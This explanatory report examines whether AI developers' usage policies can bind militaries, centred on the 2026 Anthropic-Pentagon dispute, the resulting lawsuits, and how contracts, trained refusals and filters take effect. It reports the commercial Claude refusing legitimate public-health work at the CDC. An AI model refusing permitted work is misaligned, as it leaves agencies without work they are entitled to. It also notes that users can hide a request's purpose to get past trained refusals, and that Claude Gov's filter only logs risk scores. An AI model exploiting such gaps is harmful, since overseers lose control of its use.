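# Whether private AI companies' safety policies can constrain governments in defence procurement

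## How the military buys AI and where company rules enter

Companies that develop large AI models set written rules, called usage policies, on what customers may do with the models. A typical policy forbids fraud, malware and help with building weapons, and it covers every customer unless the company grants an exception. Armed forces began buying access to these models in the 2020s for work ranging from drafting memos to finding targets. Some of that work comes close to what the policies forbid, and governments dispute whether a supplier may keep such limits when selling to a military.

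The best-known dispute is between Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Their contract collapsed in early 2026 after Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The dispute is easier to follow with some knowledge of how the Pentagon buys software and which rules bind it regardless of what suppliers want.

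### From the developer to the operator

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, usually reaches military users through several organisations. The developer trains the model. A cloud company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosts it on servers that the government has cleared for sensitive or classified data. An integrator builds the software that the military user sees, connects it to military data and has it call the model for tasks such as summarising reports. A contracting office negotiates the agreements and pays. The operator, perhaps an intelligence analyst or a targeting officer, types a question or clicks on a map and may not know which company's model produced the answer.

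Palantir, an American data-analysis company, acts as an integrator by supplying the Maven Smart System, software that combines imagery, sensor feeds and intelligence reports on one screen and helps staff find targets and plan strikes. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because its analysts could not keep up with drone video. The government disclosed in court filings in June 2026 that Maven had run a version of Grok, the model developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, during that year's war with Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited the system with supporting the use of more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

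Claude reached defence users through the same kind of chain. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) traces it using company announcements. In late 2024 Anthropic joined with Palantir to offer Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies on AWS, and in July 2025 it announced an agreement with the Pentagon itself. So the Pentagon was Anthropic's customer both directly and through Palantir.

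Each step in the supply chain has its own agreement. A developer's rules reach the operator only if the cloud company and the integrator accept them and pass them on, and a developer that sells through an integrator may have no contract with the Pentagon for that use. The government can also put pressure on a developer through its integrators. If it tells them to stop using a model, the developer loses customers it had no dispute with.

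### The kinds of agreement

Anthropic's 2025 deal was a prototype agreement under which the Pentagon could spend up to $200 million but was not obliged to spend that much. Congress lets the Pentagon pay for prototypes through "other transactions", which fall outside most ordinary procurement regulations. The two sides can negotiate nearly everything, including who owns the results and what limits apply to their use. If the Pentagon chose the supplier competitively and the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can award the supplier a production deal without a new competition.

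With a commercial licence, by contrast, the seller's terms are the starting point. Under long-standing procurement rules, the Pentagon buys commercial software under the licence the seller customarily offers the public, unless that licence conflicts with federal procurement law or fails to meet users' needs. The seller has already paid for development and sells the same product to many customers, so the government gets it sooner and more cheaply than if it commissioned its own. The seller's usage policy is part of the standard terms, though the exceptions in the rule allow the Pentagon to ask for different ones.

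Current policy steers more purchases towards commercial products. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, an instruction that took effect in September 2026 directs the department to consider software it already has, open-source software and commercial products before it develops or acquires anything new. Commercial AI comes with the seller's terms, but the government usually adds its own. Under the same instruction, suppliers of AI services approved for proprietary software development must guarantee by contract that they will not share government data or use it to train outside models, and officials must be able to audit how the services are used.

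In a subcontract, the integrator holds the main contract with the Pentagon and buys access to the model from the developer, so a limit on use may be in an agreement that the Pentagon never signed.

When the Pentagon buys a missile, it writes the requirements, pays for much or all of the development, tests the result and takes delivery, usually with broad rights in any software it funded. The manufacturer has hardly any other customers, apart from foreign governments that Washington approves, and it plays no part in firing the weapon. Manufacturers keep some control after the sale, mostly over technical data and repairs. The Pentagon has argued with them about that control for years, but the disputes concern money and maintenance, not which targets a commander may strike. A hosted AI model is closer to a service that the supplier keeps updating, so the supplier's rules may still matter after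 the sale.

### Rules that bind the military whatever the supplier wants

Even when a supplier sets no restrictions, a military is still bound by the law of armed conflict, which is based on the Geneva Conventions, other treaties and custom. This law requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to take feasible precautions. It forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage. These duties apply to both states and individuals, so a commander who acts on a model's suggestion is responsible for the strike.

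No treaty bans autonomous weapons as such, and negotiations at the United Nations have moved away from strict limits. According to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which relays a Washington Post report, the two countries' delegations got several safeguards removed from a draft in 2026. One safeguard would have required a human to verify AI-identified targets before a strike.

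Surveillance law also leaves gaps. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally requires an order from a special court before agencies wiretap people inside the United States for intelligence purposes. But agencies can buy data about Americans from commercial brokers. The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past location records from a phone company. In 2021, the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not read the ruling as covering data it buys. On that reading, an agency could lawfully feed purchased records on millions of people into an AI model, which a supplier's ban on mass surveillance would forbid.

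President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026 to speed up the use of AI in defence and intelligence. It forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" with AI and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for compliance. The ban adds little to existing law, since it covers only surveillance that was already unlawful or unauthorised. A closing clause denies outsiders any right to enforce the memorandum in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum's civil-liberties language is lip service.

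### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's own policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the department replaced it with a new version in January 2023. Neither version bans autonomous weapons or requires a "human in the loop" to approve every strike, though people often describe the policy in those terms. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, made this point about the 2012 version.

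The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can stop it. The central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive does not define "appropriate". A commander might exercise that judgment by choosing the area, the time and the type of target, and then letting the weapon find the individual targets.

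The military must also provide training and test the weapons under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or request the operator's input. Lawyers must review whether it complies with domestic and international law.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials at two points. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the research official's place. The following do not need this review:

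- semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at equipment;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

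The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the separate rules on design, testing and the law of war still apply. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023), which urged the government to limit waivers, pointed out that the directive also does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones.

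For a model like Claude, the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons matters most. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may use software to identify targets, rank them and decide when to fire, as long as an operator controls the choice of targets. A language model could therefore do much of the work leading to a strike without triggering the senior review. The directive does not apply to a model running in planning software that is not part of a weapon system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that this boundary is out of date and that the Pentagon should treat the whole software chain from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

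The directive may have changed in 2026. In his June memorandum, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. CSIS notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote in June to ask how the new version would prevent friendly fire, and questioned whether the short deadline left time to analyse the risks. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. The deadline fell on 3 September, but whether the Pentagon met it is unconfirmed. The January 2023 text is the latest confirmed version.

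NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes another change to internal guidance, a revision of targeting doctrine that the Pentagon made in April 2026 without announcing it. The new text anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas humans initiate them in current practice. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. That response can be consistent with the doctrine's plans for future systems, since the official was describing current practice.

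Staff may not always follow the softer rules. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about six tenets of responsible AI from a 2021 department memo. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Still, the office that teaches staff about the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts.

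A statute binds the Pentagon until Congress changes it, and a treaty binds it until the United States withdraws, but the department's leaders can change or cancel a directive or memo whenever they want. This is largely why a supplier might want a limit in its own contract even where Pentagon policy already sets a similar one.

### Google's exit, and two separate questions

Google's 2018 decision to leave Project Maven was the first well-known case of an AI supplier giving up defence work under pressure from its staff. Google had been supplying the Pentagon project with software to pick out objects in drone video. Thousands of employees signed a letter asking the company to stay out of "the business of war", and some resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors. A few days after the announcement, Google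 published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, a pledge it dropped in 2025.

Google left by letting a contract run out, so the government never had to decide how to treat a supplier that wanted to stay and keep its limits. Anthropic wanted to do both, and its case raises two questions that need separate answers. The first is whether the company, the military or Congress should set the terms for military AI. The second is what a government may do to a company that refuses its terms. A person can believe that elected officials should decide how the military uses AI and also that the government may do no more than buy elsewhere if a company refuses. Someone else might admire the company's limits and still accept that the state can compel it to deliver in an emergency.

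The White House memorandum directs agencies to ensure, by contract clauses or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. It separately orders agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, though it allows waivers of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's client alert, describes this as an order to drop AI companies that wish to limit government use. That description is broader than the memorandum's wording, which requires repeated conduct rather than just a wish to limit use.

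Federal agencies can end a contract with any supplier, because their contracts normally allow termination for the government's convenience. In February and March 2026 the Pentagon went further against Anthropic, taking what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions". Judges have considered those actions under procurement statutes and the First Amendment, but neither body of law settles who should write the rules for military AI.

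## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's two restrictions applied to its defence work from the start, and the Pentagon used Claude for more than a year without objecting to them. The dispute began when the department asked Anthropic to remove them. Two lawsuits followed. Judge Rita Lin decided one of them, and her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), from the other lawsuit, gives the company's account and agrees with the order on nearly every date.

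### Military use before the dispute

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security customers. Anthropic trained these models to work with classified material, which the commercial versions may refuse to handle. Court papers give both dates for the start of military use, apparently because some refer to Claude in general and others to Claude Gov.

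Anthropic applied a separate version of its usage policy to the Pentagon's work, which was looser than the commercial version. As of January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. It never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits.

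The government approved Claude for increasingly sensitive work while the limits were in place. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for agencies across the government, cleared Claude for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified data. In July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed the two-year prototype agreement with Anthropic. In August Anthropic and GSA announced a deal to offer Claude to all three branches of government.

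### The demand for all lawful uses

In September 2025 the two sides began negotiating over GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models. According to Anthropic, the department first insisted on "all lawful uses" at this point. It wanted Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude for anything the law permits.

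Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Lin's account of the facts does not list the ones Anthropic dropped. From 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued about the restrictions by email and exchanged draft contract language.

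Amodei gave a different reason for each restriction. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could kill American troops or civilians. His objection to surveillance was partly legal. He wrote that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in monitoring Americans, and that lawmakers had not foreseen this. Anthropic also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Better models could remove the objection to autonomous warfare, but they would strengthen the objection to surveillance.

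In an email of 15 January, Amodei said that Anthropic had based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its "principle of all lawful use cases".

By then the demand was official policy. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had issued the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum with a subsection headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In it he ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for buying AI services. Michael could previously have treated Anthropic's two restrictions as a matter for one contract, but accepting them after 9 January would have meant making an exception to Hegseth's instruction while the department was also negotiating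 with other AI companies.

### The Venezuela operation and the argument in public

In January 2026 US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, reportedly with some help from Claude. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, repeats this claim from Al Jazeera, but neither the article nor the court papers explain what the model did. Using Claude in a raid would not in itself have broken either restriction.

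The Pentagon's case against the company refers to an operation that Lin's order does not name. Michael wrote in March that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology during active military operations, even though the existing terms clearly allowed it. He later explained that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a company that supplies the department with operational software. The documents do not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the legality of the operation or something else, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the use. Amodei told the department before 27 February that Anthropic had no objection to it. This is weak evidence that the company would interfere in operations, but it helps explain why officials worried about a supplier with opinions on how they used its product.

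Both sides were also arguing in public by this time. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and he spoke to the New York Times on the same subject on 12 February. News reports citing unnamed sources described the negotiations. They also quoted Hegseth as saying, of the talks with Anthropic, that the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". Michael and Amodei both complained about the publicity in their emails, but according to Lin the private negotiations stayed respectful throughout.

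### The ultimatum

On 24 February Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, met Hegseth in Washington. According to Heck, whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. He said nothing about Claude being insecure or open to tampering.

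He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would immediately designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems. He also threatened to stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with it, or any other agency. His alternative threat was to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president order companies to prioritise national defence contracts. The government would declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic could not tell which threat he would carry out if it refused.

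Amodei answered publicly on 26 February. He accepted that "the Department of War, not private companies, makes military decisions", and that the department was free to choose suppliers that suited it better. He said Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But he wrote that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do", and that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to the demand.

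### The president's order and Hegseth's announcement

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" would never dictate how the military fights. He wrote that Anthropic had tried to "STRONG-ARM the Department of War" and make it obey the company's terms of service instead of the Constitution. He directed every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology and said the government would not do business with the company again. The Pentagon and other agencies already using its products would have six months to phase them out. If Anthropic was not helpful during that time, he would use the "Full Power of the Presidency" to make it comply, with "major civil and criminal consequences".

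Hegseth posted an announcement on X a little over an hour after Trump's. He accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and said its true objective was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He wrote that the department must have full access to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose. He directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and said that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He called the decision final and said the company would keep serving the department for up to six months.

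Trump's order covered the government's own use of Claude, at civilian agencies as well as the Pentagon. Hegseth issued the ban on contractors and did not limit it to defence work. As he worded it, a company that sold boots to the Army could not have used Claude for its payroll. Neither Trump nor Hegseth cited a statute.

Agencies that had taken no part in the negotiations over military use began to act the same day. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, the AI service it runs for other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. An internal message at the State Department told staff "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". On Saturday the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise a Claude model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on Monday 2 March that his department was ending all use of Anthropic's products, and the National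 Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause funded work that relied on them. The Department of Veterans Affairs followed on Tuesday.

### The formal notices

Michael and Amodei kept negotiating for several more days. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei what appears to have been new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". He added that he was running out of time.

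Later that day Anthropic received two notices dated 3 March, each informing it that Hegseth had designated it a supply chain risk. They relied on different statutes:

- 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (Section 3252), a defence procurement law that lets the secretary exclude a supplier from the Pentagon's national security systems;
- 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (Section 4713), part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets the heads of federal agencies exclude risky suppliers of information technology.

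Both designations took effect immediately. They were narrower than Hegseth's announcement, because they excluded Anthropic from certain government procurements but did not forbid defence contractors from dealing with it in their other business. The government later told Lin that the Section 3252 designation barred Anthropic from procurements involving national security systems, whether as a contractor or subcontractor.

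Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March and Anthropic received the notices on 4 March, so accounts of the designation give either date. The company did not see the determination until 19 March, ten days after it had sued. The determination came with a memorandum by Michael that set out the Pentagon's reasons. Anthropic describes this memorandum as undated, but Lin, relying on the government's index of its records, dates it to 2 March, three days after Hegseth had announced a final decision.

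The order to remove Claude from the Pentagon's systems within 180 days was issued on 5 March according to Lin, but on 6 March according to Anthropic. The department also cancelled the July 2025 agreement.

On 4 March the news site The Information published what it said was a memo Amodei had sent to his staff on 27 February, just as rival OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon. In it he called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and said the department disfavoured Anthropic partly because the company had not supported Trump. The government later cited the memo in court. However, the memo is unlikely to explain the designation, because Lin found no sign that officials knew of it when Hegseth signed the determination, the day before the memo was published.

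### What each side had offered

By the time the talks ended, Anthropic had given up most of its usage policy for military customers but still insisted on the two restrictions. Amodei had offered several times to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one, and he repeated publicly that the choice was the department's.

The Pentagon had offered to keep buying Claude if Anthropic accepted all lawful uses. Hegseth wrote on 27 February that this position "has never wavered and will never waver". Michael's email of 4 March suggests that the wording was somewhat negotiable, but Lin quotes only the email and not the draft that came with it, so it is hard to tell whether the two sides were close to agreement on the restrictions themselves or only on the rest of the contract.

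The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic asked to approve military decisions. Michael said in a court declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the restrictions. In his March memorandum, he described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Anthropic denies ever asking for such a role. Lin found no evidence that it had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy, and she treated the phone call as part of an offer to allow exceptions.

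Both descriptions could fit the same proposal. Anthropic may have thought it was being flexible by agreeing to consider exceptions at short notice, but to a commander, having to phone a company for permission during an operation would look a lot like a veto. A contract could have avoided this problem by defining the exceptions in advance, or by letting the department make them and report them afterwards.

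Amodei told the department that he knew of no case in which the restrictions had obstructed a military operation, and the government did not point Lin to one. The dispute was mostly about future uses and who would decide on them, which made it harder to settle with technical fixes. Hegseth would still have objected to a supplier's having any say even if Anthropic had shown that Claude worked well for every current mission. A Pentagon promise to obey the law would not have resolved Amodei's concern about surveillance, because he argued that the law itself had not kept up.

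### The lawsuits

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. It challenged the Section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which hears such challenges directly. That court cannot directly hear challenges to Section 3252 designations, so Anthropic challenged the other designation in a federal trial court in California, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. It did not ask either court to make the Pentagon buy Claude.

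In California, Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, holding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public statements and that the Section 3252 designation broke the statute. In Washington, a D.C. Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September, holding that Hegseth had acted within Section 4713 and the Constitution. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing en banc, by all the court's active judges, and the government opposed the request on 18 November.

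The D.C. Circuit had not announced a decision on rehearing by late November. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises Anthropic's warning that the panel's ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Foretek (2026), also in Law360, reports the government's reply that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance. This disagreement matters because appeals courts usually reserve en banc review for questions of exceptional importance or conflicts with earlier decisions. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

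On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which temporarily blocked the measures before her while the case continued. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and switch to other suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay, and the two sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. Lin did not grant Anthropic everything in her final judgment in August. She rejected its claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, as well as some claims against agencies that had done nothing or had taken only interim steps.

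The D.C. Circuit was less receptive from the beginning, refusing on 8 April to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in how the military gets AI during an active conflict. But they agreed to hear the case quickly, and held oral argument on 19 May. In early June Anthropic received the Pentagon's decision on whether to reconsider the designation. Later that month the court combined a second petition from the company with the first, and the September ruling denied both.

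While the lawsuits continued, parts of the government went on working with Anthropic. On 7 April, after briefing senior officials at several agencies, the company announced that it would make its new Mythos model available for defensive cybersecurity. Amodei met White House officials on 17 April to discuss working together on it. Around the same time, news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would collaborate with a company it considered an intolerable security risk.

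The two rulings can both stand because they concern different designations under different laws. Lin ruled against the government-wide order and the broad ban on contractors, but the Section 4713 designation remains in force. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026), a law firm's note to clients, points out that the government needed to win only one of the cases. Federal contractors that rely on Claude still face legal risk and disruption unless Anthropic gets the September ruling overturned. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that the department had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of that month.

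## How a company's limits take effect in a military system

Anthropic wrote its two restrictions into a contract, but a supplier has four other ways to limit what customers do with its model. It can train the model to refuse some requests, run filters that check requests and answers, change the model through updates, or stop providing the service. When the supplier runs the servers itself, it can use all five methods. A military may instead run the model on a classified network that the supplier cannot access, and some of these methods then stop working or come under the customer's control.

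How Anthropic's limits on Claude take effect became an issue in both lawsuits. In its *Order* (2026) of 8 April, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit left the Section 4713 designation in force while the case continued. According to Anthropic's brief, the judges also told both sides to address how Claude operates once the Pentagon has deployed it. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company filed declarations from its chief science officer and from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. Judge Lin treated their technical account as undisputed because the government offered no evidence against it.

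### Promises in the contract

A contractual limit relies on customers to enforce it themselves. According to Lin, the companies that hosted Claude for the Pentagon had agreed to the military version of the usage policy. Michael's March memorandum also refers to Anthropic's terms with the department's prime contractor. But the people who could break the policy were military staff further down the chain, who would follow it only if someone told them about it and their superiors enforced it.

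Anthropic cannot view the prompts that Pentagon staff send to Claude, so it could not check whether they follow its limits. If an analyst used the model for mass surveillance, the company would find out only from a partner, an official or a news report. It could then complain, claim breach of contract against the partner, or decline to renew the agreement. None of this would stop the analyst at the time, and the company might need classified evidence to prove the breach.

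Contracts are still better than technical methods at restricting the purpose of a task. When asked to match names against phone records, a model may be unable to tell whether the records belong to a few foreign suspects or to millions of Americans. A contract can allow the first use and forbid the second without anyone having to train the model to distinguish them.

### What the two restrictions cover

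Lin describes the restrictions as bans on "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare" and does not define either term in her statement of the facts. Anthropic's brief uses slightly wider language, describing a ban on using Claude "in connection with" the two activities. The difference could matter if Claude were used in planning software that decides where to send drones that then pick their own targets. Claude would not control the weapons, but its work would be connected with autonomous warfare.

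The surveillance restriction covers only mass surveillance of Americans. It does not cover surveillance of foreigners abroad, and an agency could use Claude to investigate a single American if the law allowed it. The restriction's wording does not specify how many people an agency must watch for surveillance to count as "mass", or whether foreigners living in the United States are protected.

The restriction on warfare leaves the military free to have Claude identify targets, rank them and draft strike plans for an officer to approve. It does not obviously cover autonomous cyberattacks or weapons that destroy only equipment, and the January 2026 policy expressly allowed offensive cyber operations. It is harder to decide whether the restriction covers a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. The Pentagon's directive classes such a weapon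 as autonomous. But *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026), a law professor's essay on Anthropic's published principles for Claude, describes the restriction as a ban on "fully autonomous weapons", which might not include a weapon under supervision.

Amodei said in June 2026 that if the military had used Claude in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that use would not have violated either of Anthropic's restrictions. This is consistent with their wording, provided that a person decided to attack. The restriction on warfare depends on who makes the decision, so an officer who approves the wrong target from a list that Claude produced has kept to Anthropic's terms, even if the attack violates the law of armed conflict.

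The restriction therefore doesn't fully address Amodei's reason for it, that Claude was too unreliable. Claude can be just as unreliable when it helps an officer choose targets, and the restriction relies on the officer to catch any mistakes. At the rate the Pentagon's Cameron Stanley described for Maven, the staff involved would have had to deal with a new target about every three minutes.

In November 2026 Michael claimed that Anthropic's terms also bar battlefield management and weapons development. The court papers give little support to the battlefield management claim. Michael himself accepted in his March memorandum that the existing terms allowed the use of Claude in "our warfighting systems". Press reports collected by Abiri describe US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, using Claude within Maven during the March strikes on Iran. Its staff reportedly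 used the model to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. Amodei's statement about Minab suggests that he did not consider this sort of work a breach.

There is less evidence on weapons development. In its brief, Anthropic says the original military policy prohibited the two disputed uses "among other things", but doesn't list the others. Commercial usage policies often forbid help with building weapons, so the military policy may have had a similar rule at some point. Michael could be right about an earlier version, or about Anthropic's commercial terms. But by the time the talks collapsed, the company was insisting only on the two restrictions.

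### Refusals trained into the model

A developer can train a model to decline certain requests by rewarding it for doing so. The tendency becomes part of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so the model will refuse wherever it runs, even without a connection to the supplier. On a classified network, the supplier does not see these refusals.

Training can fail in two ways. A model may comply with a request its developer wanted it to refuse, especially if the user hides the purpose, and on a classified network the developer would never know. It may also refuse legitimate work, as the commercial version of Claude did in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Lin does not describe the prompts that Claude refused, but the agency has good reason to ask about dangerous diseases, and developers often make their public models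 cautious on that subject.

Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC. In an email to Michael sent in December 2025 or later, the company called the problem "almost resolved", so the fix was probably not immediate. The government's lawyers repeatedly cited the incident as a reason to distrust Anthropic. Lin found nothing to suggest that the CDC thought the company had acted maliciously or even negligently. The incident is better evidence of the ordinary problem that a model trained for the general public can get in the way of specialists. A delay that a health agency can tolerate might be unacceptable in a military operation.

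Intelligence agencies could run into the same problem with classified material if they used the commercial Claude instead of Claude Gov. Lin's statement of the facts describes no case in which Claude Gov refused an intelligence task. Lin also wrote that, apart from the negotiations over the restrictions, Anthropic had received only positive feedback from government customers about Claude's performance.

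Anthropic publishes much of what it tries to train into its general models. In January 2026 it released a 79-page "constitution" that describes the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have and explains the reasons for them. In it, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. This passage might well lead military commanders to ask whether Claude would follow orders.

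Abiri argues that Anthropic's constitution does not govern military deployments. In it, Anthropic says it wrote the document for "mainline, general-access Claude models" and that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Anthropic also told TIME that models deployed to the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". Abiri concludes that the constitution played no part in the Pentagon dispute and that the real limits were contractual. He finds it troubling that Anthropic's most elaborate safeguards do not apply where the ethical stakes are highest.

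Lin calls the military usage policy "a purely contractual limit", which supports Abiri's account of where the two restrictions come from. But Abiri's broader claim goes further than the statements he quotes. A model that does not "fully fit" the constitution may still have learned parts of it, and Lin notes that Claude Gov has some of the commercial version's protections. Abiri suspects that Anthropic may have no published rules for its military models. If so, outsiders cannot tell what Claude Gov would refuse, though the Pentagon can learn a good deal by testing it.

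### Filters around the model

A filter is a separate program that checks a model's inputs and outputs. It can block an answer or log the exchange for review. The organisation that runs the system normally controls the filter, so on a classified network the supplier may have no access to it. Anthropic's commercial safeguards can detect activity the company considers harmful as it happens, and can sometimes intervene.

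Claude Gov has a much weaker filter. According to Lin, it records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything or affect the model's behaviour, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. A user whose prompt broke the usage policy would therefore carry on as before if the filter missed the prompt or if nobody with access to the scores checked them.

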